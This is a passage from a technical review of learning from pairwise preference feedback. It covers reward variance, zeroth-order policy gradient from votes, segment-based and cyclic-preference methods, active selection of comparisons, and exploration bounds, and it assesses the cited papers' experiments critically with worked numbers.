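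A reward model can also train a policy poorly even when it ranks every answer correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while a policy gradient depends on the gaps between them. If a reward model correctly scores answer A ahead by 0.01 on the wine-stain pair, the policy learns a hundred times more slowly than it would with a gap of 1.

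Multiplying all the rewards by a constant may not be enough. Suppose there is a third answer, C, which is rude and almost never given by the policy. One reward model scores A, B and C as 0.01, 0 and −1, which is the right order, but nearly all the spread is between C and the other two. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which wrongly puts C above B. The second model gets one of the three comparisons wrong, but it moves the policy towards A far faster.

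Razin and colleagues quantify this using the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −⅓. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also construct cases in which a perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily slower than one that misorders almost every pair. The proofs assume exact gradients and tiny steps, and the constructed cases also give every answer its own adjustable probability. But their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same effect. In some of them, a proxy reward model trained the policy better than the true reward because it separated the policy's answers more clearly.

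Random flips can slow training in the same way. On the wine-stain pair, the shrinkage from 20% flips cuts the reward variance by about two thirds. A lower β can compensate, but it also moves the policy faster towards any shared error the reward model has learned.

The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model, so the best reward model for training one policy may be a bad one for training another. A reward model trained on a weak policy's answers may distinguish rude answers from polite ones but not good answers from excellent ones. It can improve that weak policy quickly at first, then provide almost no gradient once most of the answers are good.

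## Can a policy gradient be estimated from comparisons alone?

A reward model that barely separates a policy's answers gives almost no gradient, even when people can still tell those answers apart. Trainers could instead ask people to compare outputs from the current policy and estimate the policy gradient directly from the votes, without a reward model. DPO also works without a reward model, but its derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem. Estimating a policy gradient doesn't require that solution, because the gradient is just the direction in which expected reward rises from the current policy.

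### The gradient as an average over pairs

The likelihood-ratio formula multiplies each output's reward by ∇ log π(y | x), which statisticians call the score function. It has an equivalent form for pairs. If y₁ and y₂ are independent samples from the policy for the same prompt, with rewards r₁ and r₂, then

∇J = ½ E[ (r₁ − r₂) ( ∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x) ) ].

*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves this by multiplying out the brackets. Two of the four products combine an output's reward with its own score function, and each averages to ∇J. The other two combine one output's reward with the other's score function, and each averages to zero because the samples are independent and the score function has a mean of zero. The total is 2∇J, which explains the ½.

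In the wine-stain example, the score function is 0.6 for answer A and −0.4 for answer B, a difference of 1. Two sampled answers differ 48% of the time. Half of 0.48 is 0.24, which is the same gradient per unit of reward difference as before.

### What a one-bit label loses

The identity depends on the size of r₁ − r₂, but a vote gives only its sign. Suppose a trainer replaces the difference with +1 when the first output wins and −1 when it loses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this label averages 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the first output wins. When the rewards are close, that average is about half their difference, so the update points in the right direction. The average levels off as the difference grows. It is 0.46 for a difference of 1, 0.99 for a difference of 5, and 1.00 for a difference of 19. The update therefore raises the policy's chance of beating its own current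 outputs, which doesn't always raise the expected reward.

Suppose a robot's slow gait always earns 19 points. Its fast gait earns 20 points in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth the robot falls and earns nothing. The slow gait is better by 1 point on average, yet under Bradley-Terry label noise the fast gait wins 66% of comparisons, because a 19-point loss counts as only one lost comparison. Training on these one-bit labels would therefore favor the fast gait despite its lower average score.

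A DPO-style loss distorts the gradient in another way, because it replaces the reward difference with its own update weight. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the pair with the much smaller reward difference gets the larger update. In the first pair, the better output's reward is 10 higher and the policy very slightly favours that output, which gives a weight of 0.50. In the second, the better output's reward is only 0.01 higher but the policy strongly favours the worse one, which gives a weight of 0.92.

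Their own problems involve choosing which customers to visit or which items to pack, so a computer can calculate every reward exactly. Weighting each pair by its reward difference worked better than the unweighted loss on four kinds of problem. They also prove that the update approaches the policy gradient as the weights approach the reward differences, but they don't prove that training converges.

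People can't state the reward difference between two options as a number, but we can estimate it from enough votes on the same pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference equals the log-odds of p, the probability that a voter prefers the first option to the second.

### Zeroth-order policy gradient

Policy search from comparisons is older than DPO. Akrour and colleagues (2011) and Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) used evolutionary search, which generates variants of a policy and keeps the ones whose behaviour people prefer. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) took a Bayesian approach and compared short stretches of behaviour starting from the same state. None of these methods had a guarantee on how many comparisons it would need.

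Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, provide a guarantee for a method, ZPG, that also tries out variants. "Zeroth-order" means that it uses only the values of policies and never differentiates them. Each update has five steps:

1. Pick a random direction v, of length 1, in the space of the policy's d parameters. Make a second policy by moving the parameters a small distance h along v.
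2. Run both policies to produce N pairs of trajectories, with one trajectory from each policy in every pair.
3. Ask M judges about each pair, and record the share s of votes for the second policy's trajectory.
4. Convert each share into a reward difference and average over the pairs. The conversion inverts the link function, which turns reward differences into preference probabilities. For the Bradley–Terry model the link is σ, and its inverse is the log-odds.
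5. Move the parameters along v if the second policy did better, and the opposite way if it did worse, in proportion to the average difference.

The gradient estimate behind the last step is

ĝ = (d/h) × [ average of σ⁻¹(s) over the N pairs ] × v.

Dividing by h turns a difference in value into a slope. One random direction captures only 1/d of the gradient on average, and multiplying by d corrects for this.

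ZPG doesn't use a formula for the optimal policy, so it still works when chance affects the result of an action, as when wind blows a robot off course. Zhang and Ying point out that DPO's derivation doesn't cover such cases. ZPG also works with any known link function that is strictly increasing and equals ½ at a difference of zero. If each preference label is flipped with the same probability ε, both properties still hold, so a trainer who knows ε can invert ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u) instead of σ(u).

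### Why one vote is not enough

With one judge, the share s is 0 or 1, so its log-odds are −∞ or +∞. Assigning finite values to a win and a loss doesn't solve the problem, because the average of the assigned values is always linear in p, while the log-odds follow a curve.

Even ten judges all agree 35% of the time at p = 0.9, and a single infinite value would ruin the average over all N pairs. Zhang and Ying therefore trim the share. In their experiments they raise any share below 0.001 to 0.001 and lower any above 0.999 to 0.999, which keeps the estimated reward difference between -6.9 and 6.9. On the wine-stain pair, where the true difference is 1, the estimate then averages 3.2 with one vote, 1.3 with ten and 1.01 with a hundred. Collecting more pairs doesn't remove this bias, because it has the same sign on every pair like this one.

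Trimming can also bring back the problem that inverting the votes was meant to solve. In the gait example, it shrinks the 19-point loss to 6.9, so the average becomes 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.21 and the update favours the fast gait again. Flipped votes have the same effect if they are not corrected for. At ε = 0.1, differences of 1 and −19 are estimated as 0.78 and −2.20, and the average is 0.48. The theory uses a looser trim, set at the most extreme probability any pair could have. If differences can reach 20 points, that probability is about 2 in a billion, which is too small for any real panel to measure.

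### How many votes the guarantee requires

Let H be the number of steps in a trajectory, which is also the most reward a trajectory can earn. Zhang and Ying prove that, after T updates, the squared length of the gradient is on average at most of order

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N.

The term with T comes from taking a limited number of steps in random directions. The term with M comes from errors in the vote shares, which the inverse link function turns into bias. The term with N comes from randomness in the trajectories, since the same policy earns different rewards on different runs. A gradient of zero marks a stationary point, where no small change improves the policy, although a very different policy might be much better.

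The bias also limits how small the perturbation h can be. In ordinary zeroth-order methods, a smaller h gives a more accurate slope, but here it also magnifies the vote bias, which the estimate divides by h. The theorem therefore sets h² to the order of 1/√M or H/√(dN), whichever is larger.

To find the total number of votes, set each term equal to a target G for the squared gradient. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives T = Hd/G, M = d⁴/G² and N = H²d³/G². The product is

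TMN = H³d⁸/G⁵,

and Zhang and Ying's exact result adds a factor of log(d/G).

With ten parameters, ten steps and G = 0.1, the formula requires 1,000 updates, ten million pairs per update and a million votes per pair, or 10¹⁶ votes in total. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the total by 256. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the factor d⁸ alone is about 10⁷⁹.

These figures are still optimistic, because they set the hidden constants to 1. The term with M is also proportional to the square of the steepest slope of the inverse link function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that slope is about e^H, or 22,000 for H = 10. This slope is the reciprocal of the flatness factor γ, which also increased the bounds for robust DPO. The number of votes is therefore polynomial in H only if the slope stays fixed as trajectories get longer.

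### Tests against DPO and PPO

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a 5 × 5 grid in which about half the squares carried a random reward or penalty. A simulated agent started in the centre and took 20 steps, and each move went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. The policy had 100 parameters. ZPG made 1,000 updates, each using 1,000 pairs with 1,000 votes per pair, or a billion votes in total. At ten seconds a vote, one person would need more than 300 years to cast them. The formula would require about 8 × 10¹⁹ votes for G = 1, so ZPG can evidently work with far fewer votes than its guarantee requires. Christiano and colleagues used a reward model and needed about 700 comparisons to train simulated robots, though the tasks were different.

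The table shows the average reward of the final policies. The Weibull model is an asymmetric alternative to Bradley–Terry in which judges spot the better trajectory more easily if they see it first. ZBCPG is a version of ZPG that perturbs one random block of parameters at a time.

| Method | Bradley–Terry, 1,000 votes per pair | Weibull, 1,000 votes | Weibull, 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
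| ZBCPG | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model and PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

ZPG's lead over PPO is uncertain. The published error margins of about 0.09 come from repeated evaluations of the trained policies, not repeated training runs. ZBCPG's score rose by 0.26 when the panel shrank from 1,000 judges to 100, and fewer votes can't have caused the rise, so scores probably vary between training runs by more than the 0.14 points separating ZPG from PPO in the first column. PPO also had a KL penalty, which may have lowered its score, while ZPG had none.

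DPO's failure is much too large to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence that random outcomes caused the DPO loss to fail. Online DPO used nearly the same set-up, but with the current policy as the reference instead of the fixed starting policy, and scored about 1.7. Most of the gap therefore comes from keeping DPO close to a poor starting policy.

ZPG's reward fluctuated more during training than the baselines' rewards, especially with a smaller panel. Zhang and Ying suspect that this is because ZPG has no KL penalty. They also split the panel into groups to run several perturbations at once. This sped up training, but each pair got fewer votes and the final policy was worse. Whether repeated votes are more useful than votes on new pairs is a separate question.

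### Using only the sign

*Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) avoids the inversion. It uses a form of stochastic gradient descent that minimises a cost with one comparison per step. Each step perturbs the parameters in a random direction, compares one noisy evaluation of each version, and moves a fixed distance toward whichever did better.

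Every update moves the parameters the same distance, which limits the variance because an outlier evaluation can't move them further than an ordinary one. The step size is proportional to 1/√T, so individual errors can cancel over a long run. Near the optimum, the steps stay the same length but their average shrinks, so progress slows.

According to the paper's abstract, the method converges to a stationary point, but the theorem is weaker when there is noise. It bounds the average length of the gradient by a term of order 1/√T plus the noise levels of the gradients and the evaluations, which don't shrink with longer training. Reducing the perturbation size h wouldn't help, because the proof divides the evaluation noise by h, and increasing it makes the slope estimate less accurate.

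Part of this floor may come from the proof rather than the method. If the noise has the same distribution for both versions, the better version still wins more than half the time, so small steps should keep making progress. The floor is real when the noise differs between versions. In the gait example, the fast gait wins most comparisons, so more comparisons would make the wrong update more certain.

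Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated control system with one adjustable parameter, running ten trials at each of two noise levels. Both the method and a benchmark that used the actual costs approached the best setting. A single parameter can move in only two directions, so the test shows little about large policies, where a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

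### Short segments and reused votes

ZPG learns about one direction per update and then discards the votes. *SP3O* addresses both problems. In it, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, return to score functions, which give the slope for every parameter at once. In each round, the current policy produces some trajectories, and the algorithm cuts them into segments of m steps. Judges vote on random pairs of segments, and the log-odds of the vote share give an estimated difference in value, D. Several gradient steps then use the same votes to increase the average of

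D × w₁ × w₂.

Here w₁ is the product, over the actions in the first segment, of each action's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. The weight w₂ does the same for the second segment but uses the policy from the previous step, so it acts as a constant. This reweighting, called importance sampling, corrects for changes in the policy since the data were collected. At the start of a round both weights are 1, and the gradient is D times the first segment's score function. This matches the pairwise identity on average, because the identity's two halves contribute equally and keeping only one of them offsets dropping the factor of ½.

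Importance weights become unstable over long segments. If the policy has made every action 10% more probable, w₁ is 1.6 for a segment of 5 steps, 6.7 for 20 and 117 for 50. SP3O therefore clips each action's ratio to a band around 1, as PPO does, but the clipped ratios still multiply. With a limit of 20% and a positive D, the product of the two weights could reach 6 for segments of 5 steps and 83 million for 50. Much of the control over variance evidently comes from keeping segments short.

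A short segment may not show the eventual outcome, so the judge has to guess what would happen next. Assmus and colleagues assume that judges compare the reward within each segment plus an imperfect estimate of the reward to come. If those estimates are right, comparing segments gives the gradient for the whole task, up to a constant factor, at the start of each round.

When the judges' estimates are imperfect, the choice of segment length m trades one error against another. For a fixed amount of viewing, longer segments mean fewer of them, and the resulting error grows with √m. The error from bad estimates shrinks as m grows, because the estimates concern rewards further in the future, which count for less. Going from 5 to 50 steps multiplies the first error by 3.2 and, with a discount of 1% per step, cuts the second by 36%. The bound treats the judges' values as known, so it omits the error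 from the randomness of their votes.

The robot tests used three simulated bodies (Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer), with 50 votes per pair and 100 random seeds. At the longest time horizon, SP3O beat ZPG, online DPO and P3O (an earlier pairwise version of PPO) with at least one of its three segment lengths. ZPG got worse on all three bodies as the horizon grew, which isn't surprising with only 25 pairs per update. In a separate test on HalfCheetah, the best segment length increased with the number of steps judges could view, as the theory predicts.

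However, the simulated judges had an unrealistic advantage. Assmus and colleagues set the "guess" about the future to the reward that the robot earned in the rest of the run. A judge of a 5-step segment therefore knew how the run ended, while a person watching the same clip would not. SP3O's judges were shown as many steps as the judges for online DPO and P3O, but their votes also reflected later steps that they were not shown.

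Assmus and colleagues used SP3O to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text. The segments were sentences, and an automatic toxicity score decided each comparison. SP3O achieved lower toxicity than online DPO at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and did about as well as P3O. When the continuations grew from 64 tokens to 256, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer steps, while online DPO and P3O slowed down. The researchers discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.05 and used no random votes, so this experiment doesn't test tolerance to noisy labels.

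### Preferences that run in a circle

All these methods assume that the preferences come from an underlying reward or cost. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It starts from a preference function that assigns a number to any two moments of behaviour, positive if the first is better, and allows these preferences to contain cycles. The aim is to find a policy that no other policy beats on average.

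Their algorithm, hedged policy iteration (HPI), scores each action by how it compares, on average, with the moments that the current policy visits. It treats this score as a reward and uses standard reinforcement learning to estimate Q(s, a), the long-run value of action a in state s. The new policy is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/b ).

This has the same form as the solution to the KL-penalised problem, with the previous policy as the reference and b in place of β, so a large b keeps each step small.

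Small steps alone would not be enough, because a policy that chases cyclic preferences can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. HPI therefore averages over the behaviour of all the policies it has produced. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, after K rounds, no policy beats this average by more than

4Cτ√( log(number of actions) / K ),

where C is the largest possible preference and τ measures how long a policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. With four actions, reducing this limit to a tenth of Cτ takes about 2,200 rounds. The proof assumes exact values of Q. The deep-learning version estimates them from samples and by default returns the last policy, without the averaging on which the proof depends. A variant, HPI-Clip, limits each update with PPO-style clipping.

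The main experiments used 13 simulated robot tasks of up to 2,048 steps each and compared HPI with self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), an earlier method for preferences that may be cyclic. In 11 of the tasks the preference was the difference in reward, so the algorithms received exact numbers rather than votes. On these 11, HPI-Clip learned significantly faster than SPPO on 7 and more slowly on 1, while HPI learned significantly faster on 6 and more slowly on 1. Both were also faster on the two tasks with cyclic preferences. In one of those, a robot's walking was judged so that height beat speed, speed beat stability, and stability beat height.

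Colaço Carr and colleagues also tested the methods with learned preferences instead of exact ones. They saved 500 trajectories from an earlier training run, sampled 100,000 comparisons from them, and trained three preference models on those comparisons. HPI-Clip again beat SPPO on 7 of the 11 ordinary tasks and lost on 1, while HPI beat SPPO on 8 and lost on 1. Both also beat SPPO on the two cyclic tasks.

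HPI therefore keeps its advantage despite the errors of a learned model, but the test was fairly easy. The earlier run had learned from the true preferences, so its trajectories probably included good behaviour that a trainer starting from scratch would not yet have seen. The approach also brings back a learned model, which can pass on shared errors in the labels just as a reward model can.

SPPO's weakness seems to come from applying one preference to a whole trajectory. When Colaço Carr and colleagues varied the number of steps over which SPPO averaged the preferences, longer stretches gave worse results in most tasks, and the shortest nearly matched HPI-Clip. SP3O also benefits from short segments. But people would find it hard to compare two single moments of a robot's movement, and a simulation that supplies exact preferences doesn't show that difficulty.

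## Which comparisons are worth asking for when labels are scarce?

Methods that train on comparisons usually collect labels for whatever pairs the policy produces. A trainer who can afford only a few thousand labels can choose the pairs instead. Labels are slow and costly to collect. Liu and colleagues report that each human-labelled pair in their dataset took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week.

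### Close pairs are informative but easy to get wrong

If an annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, a label carries the most information when the two outputs are nearly tied. But close pairs are also the ones annotators disagree about most and a careless annotator is most likely to mislabel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the share of correct labels as a function of the annotator's ability and the gap between the outputs.

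Suppose a trainer can request a label on either a close pair, where p = 0.55, or an obvious pair, where p = 0.9. The table shows the information in one label, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Flip rate | Close pair | Obvious pair, same flip rate | Obvious pair, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.248 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.035 | 0.090 |
| 20% | 0.089 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| 30% | 0.039 | 0.006 | 0.090 |

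With clean labels, the close pair is worth nearly three times as much as the obvious pair. This advantage grows if annotators flip labels on both pairs at the same rate. But if they flip labels only on the close pair, the obvious pair becomes the better choice once the flip rate reaches just under 20%. A high overall flip rate is therefore a reason to avoid close pairs only if the flips are concentrated there. Repeated votes on close pairs can't show whether this is the case, so the trainer would have to check a sample of the labels carefully.

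The choice of comparisons also depends on their price. If a close pair takes longer to judge and costs $0.70, while an obvious one costs $0.10, a dollar buys 0.35 units of information from close pairs and 0.90 from obvious ones, even when no labels are flipped.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* suggests making comparisons easier by pairing answers to different prompts. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap between answers is larger across prompts than within one, so annotators get more labels right. However, more accurate labels aren't necessarily more informative, since the label on an obvious pair is predictable and adds little information. Ordinary DPO also can't use cross-prompt labels, because the normalizing term Z(x) cancels only when both answers share a prompt, so the trainer would need a reward model.

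### A close pair or an unfamiliar one?

A reward model may predict 50% for a pair because it has learned that the outputs are equally good, or because it has learned nothing about them. More labels help mainly in the second case, which is called epistemic uncertainty.

We can distinguish close pairs from uncertain ones with an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained on the same labels from different starting points. If ten models all predict 0.5, the pair is close. If five predict 0.9 and five predict 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the labels so far don't show which output is better.

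Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, built an ensemble of ten small networks on top of a frozen language model, Gemini Nano. A penalty holds each network near its own random starting point, so the networks agree only where the labels have pulled them together. For each prompt, Gemini Nano writes 100 candidate answers, and a method called double Thompson sampling picks two of them:

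1. Draw one of the ten networks at random and take the answer it scores highest.
2. Draw a network again and take its highest-scoring answer. If that is the same answer, redraw up to 30 times, then pick a random one.

Both answers therefore have some chance of being the best. Another method, infomax, picks the pair for which the networks' predicted preferences vary most. Suppose six networks score answer A highest, four score B highest, and all ten put C last but disagree about how bad it is. Infomax may choose a pair that includes C, while double Thompson sampling compares A with B.

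In the tests, infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 queries to match ordinary sampling with 30,000. At 2,500 labels a week, that would cut labelling from twelve weeks to just over one. The best method without an ensemble, which favoured answers that a single reward model scored highly, also did much worse than double Thompson sampling. The ensemble predicted individual labels about as well as a single network did, so its advantage came from showing where the predictions were unreliable.

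These savings depend on an unusually well-behaved judge. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro scored the answers, and the simulated judge drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model. The labels were quite random, since two labels on the same pair agreed 62% of the time on average, as they would with p = 0.75. But the experiment added no careless errors, either across all pairs or concentrated on close ones. Errors on close pairs could hurt double Thompson sampling, because it can keep asking about the two best answers even when they are known to be almost equal, as tiny differences between the networks still decide which answer each scores highest. The experiment also left the language model unchanged and used the learned reward model to choose the best of 100 answers.

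*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole policies. Its method, PSPL, starts from an existing set of labelled trajectories and keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and over how the environment responds to actions. In each round, it draws two samples from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies once and asks a rater which run was better. The rater model has separate parameters for how consistently raters follow their own view of the reward and how close that view is to the truth. Assuming a finite number of states and actions, Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the final policy's expected shortfall shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, and that better initial data reduce it further.

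### Exploration by optimism

Double Thompson sampling can only choose among answers sampled from the policy. If the policy gives the best answer a probability of one in a million, a sample of 100 candidates will almost never include it.

Online DPO has the same problem. In each round it samples two answers from the current policy, gets a label and retrains on all the labels so far. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with only two answers in which online DPO can remain at least 1/8 short of the optimal value for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

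Their remedy, XPO, compares an answer from the current policy with an answer ỹ from the reference policy and adds one term to the DPO loss:

sum of −log σ(z) over the labelled pairs + α × sum of log π(ỹ | x) over the reference answers.

Minimising the added term lowers the probability of answers that the reference policy already gives, which moves probability to less familiar ones. This is a form of optimism, as the derivation of DPO shows. In that derivation, β log( π(ỹ | x)/π_ref(ỹ | x) ) equals the answer's reward minus β log Z(x), where β log Z(x) is the highest value that the KL-penalised objective can reach on that prompt. Lowering π(ỹ | x) therefore amounts to assuming that this value is well above the familiar answer's reward, and so that a better answer exists. If one does, the policy finds it; otherwise the new answer loses its comparisons, and the DPO part of the loss corrects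 the assumption.

Suppose the reference policy almost always answers B, and every sampled pair consists of two Bs. The margin is then zero for any policy, so the labels provide no gradient. The added term still moves probability toward A, and once a sampled pair contains both A and B, its label is informative.

Xie and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithms,

shortfall ≤ (V + r_max) e^(2r_max) √( C log|Π| / T ).

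Here T is the number of comparisons, r_max is the range of possible rewards, V limits how large the policy's implicit rewards can be, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The coverability C measures how well the best single distribution of answers covers what every policy in the class might write. Earlier bounds depended instead on how well the starting policy covered those answers. When there are only two possible answers, C is at most 2, even if the starting policy gives one of them a probability of one in a million.

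### Why a wide range of rewards is so costly

The main weakness of this guarantee is the factor e^(2r_max). Solving for T, the required number of comparisons, squares this factor, so widening the reward range from 1 to 5 multiplies T by about nine million before counting the other factors.

The cause is the flat end of the logistic curve, which also increased the bounds for robust DPO. Suppose two excellent answers have rewards of 10 and 9, and the trainer compares each with a bad answer whose reward is 0. The better one loses 4.5 comparisons in 100,000 and the other loses 12.3. Telling them apart this way with reasonable confidence takes about 110,000 labels for each answer. Comparing them directly takes about 20 labels in total, because the better one wins 73% of the time. If careless clicks flip just 1% of labels, the indirect method needs about 14 million labels per answer, because accidental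 losses far outnumber real ones.

So the choice of opponent matters as much as the choice of answer. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SE-POPO, an algorithm that trains a policy against a fixed opponent for a number of rounds, then makes the resulting policy the next opponent. The policy gains at least a constant amount of reward in each stage, so about r_max stages are enough to produce an opponent close to the best policy. SE-POPO also changes the optimism term to reward a high predicted chance of beating the opponent. That chance can't exceed 1, so assuming that an answer is 20 points better instead of 10 barely increases the term.

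With these changes, the upper bound on the number of comparisons grows with r_max to the seventh power. Raising r_max from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound by ten million, compared with about 4 × 10¹⁵ for the exponential factor in XPO's bound. That increase is still discouraging, but the method may need far fewer comparisons than the bound.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how optimism can fail with other opponents. In one example with three possible answers, the algorithm draws both answers in each comparison from the current policy. Optimism about the two bad answers makes the policy compare them with each other repeatedly, so it doesn't learn how they compare with the good one. In another example, the opponent is a fixed reference policy that nearly always gives a terrible answer. Both of the other answers beat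 it, so the policy can't learn which of them is better. Each failure has a fixed probability of lasting for an exponentially large number of rounds.

Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. The total shortfall over T rounds then grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and only polynomially with everything else. This rate approaches the usual √T as β approaches zero. At β = 1 it is T^(2/3), so cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds, rather than 100 times as many. They conjecture that removing the exponential makes some slowdown unavoidable. Their result covers choosing from a fixed list of answers with no prompts, which is a much simpler setting than a language model.

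Chen and colleagues tested the practical versions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model over three rounds of training, with a reward model supplying the labels. The table gives win rates.

| Method | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 73.0 | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3 | 40.1 |

Chen and colleagues say that SE-POPO wins by a large margin, but on held-out prompts all the methods are within one point of each other. Xie and colleagues found that XPO beat iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 29.4 to 27.3, but warned that repeating a run with another seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points. Both optimistic methods also produced answers about 4% longer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the added term. The theory is convincing about what can go wrong, but these experiments are too small to show that optimism greatly reduces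 the number of labels needed in practice.

The choice of opponent had a clearer effect. DPO's win rate rose from 87.0% to 91.2% between the second and third rounds when both answers came from the current policy, but only from 86.8% to 89.4% when one came from the starting model. This fits the argument that a policy learns little from beating a weak opponent.

### Small margins or confident errors?

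A simpler rule chooses pairs by the policy's own predicted margins. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, sampled eight answers to each prompt from a Llama-3 model already trained with DPO, which gives 28 possible pairs. They then got a label for the pair with the smallest predicted margin, the pair with the largest, or a random pair. Training on the smallest-margin pairs produced the best policies, and training on the largest-margin pairs produced the worst. Over three rounds, selecting small-margin pairs kept improving the policy, while random selection eventually made it worse.

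SAGE appears to do the opposite. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, look for pairs that the policy confidently gets wrong. Their loss treats the chosen and rejected answers separately. If p is the probability that the policy gives to an answer's correct label, the answer's score is

(1 − p)² / [ p(1 − p) ],

with a small constant added to the denominator. The numerator measures how much the policy has to learn from the label. The denominator is the curvature of the loss, which is highest at p = 0.5, where a small change in the policy alters the gradient most. SAGE adds the two answers' scores, divides by their total length and trains only on the highest-scoring pairs. It recalculates the scores during training, because a pair's usefulness changes as the policy learns. The rank correlation between early and late scores fell below 0.5.

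SAGE uses the label to choose pairs and Yang and colleagues' rule doesn't, so the two rules conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the policy's probabilities are accurate, and let a label's value be the square of its DPO update weight. At a margin of 0, the value is always 0.25. At a margin of 3, there is a 95% chance that the label agrees with the policy and has a value of 0.002, and a 5% chance that it disagrees and has a value of 0.91. The average is only 0.045, so choosing pairs with small margins before labeling saves labels. Once the labels are in, the trainer can use SAGE to pick out the rare disagreements, which saves computation.

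Both tests also avoided the problem of bad labels. Yang and colleagues used a reward model as both the judge and the definition of the truth, so the judge couldn't make careless errors on close pairs. They acknowledge ignoring that some pairs are harder to judge than others. Wu and colleagues used 4,134 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one with the right final answer and one with a wrong one, so when the policy confidently disagreed with a label, the policy was nearly always wrong. A small margin doesn't show whether a pair is close or merely unfamiliar.

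With human labels, SAGE could select mostly mislabeled pairs. Suppose the policy orders 90% of pairs correctly and 10% incorrectly, always with a margin of 3. If no labels are flipped, every label that contradicts the policy is a useful correction. If 10% are flipped, half of the contradicting labels are wrong, and if 25% are flipped, three quarters are. ROPO drops high-loss pairs for this reason, but SAGE would keep most of them.

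On problems with checkable answers, SAGE's gains look real but modest. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SAGE averaged 37.3 over eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.1 for training on every pair, with five seeds each and a standard deviation of 0.6. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 59.0 and 56.6 in a single run.

The stability explanation is less certain. High-curvature pairs caused a gradient spike in 21% of the steps that included them, compared with 5% for low-curvature pairs. But for a single answer, the score simplifies to (1 − p)/p, which rises as p falls, as the loss does, so dividing by the curvature leaves individual answers in the same order. It can change the order of pairs only because SAGE adds two scores, which favours pairs with one very badly misjudged answer. In a single run, SAGE scored 37.5 and selection by the current loss scored 36.3, so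 the change in order may matter, but it isn't clear that stability is the reason.

### Repeated votes or new pairs?

A trainer who can collect 3,000 votes could label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. Statistical theory usually favours labelling more pairs. A label with flip rate ε is worth about (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one, by the earlier rule of thumb. At ε = 0.2, three pairs labelled once are together worth about 1.08 clean labels. One pair labelled three times is worth about 0.63, because the majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. For the same number of votes, new pairs are worth at least a third more than repeated labels at every flip rate below one half, and they also cover more kinds of output.

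*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reaches the same conclusion for classification. When examples are cheap and annotation is expensive, it is better to label many examples once each, provided the workers' quality is above a threshold. If a trainer collects several votes per example, methods that use every vote learn faster than methods that combine the votes into one label, but only if the model of how people vote is right or can be learned (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022, *How many labelers do you have?*). Methods that use combined labels are more robust.

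Repeating a comparison can still be worthwhile when the pairs themselves are hard to produce, for example if each one requires two runs of a real robot. In the calculation above, collecting three votes on one pair becomes the better choice once preparing a pair takes more than about 1.7 times the effort of collecting a vote. Repetition also helps when a method needs to know the size of a preference, as zeroth-order policy gradient does, or when the loss would otherwise lead the policy to memorise single labels. The repeated votes must come from different people.

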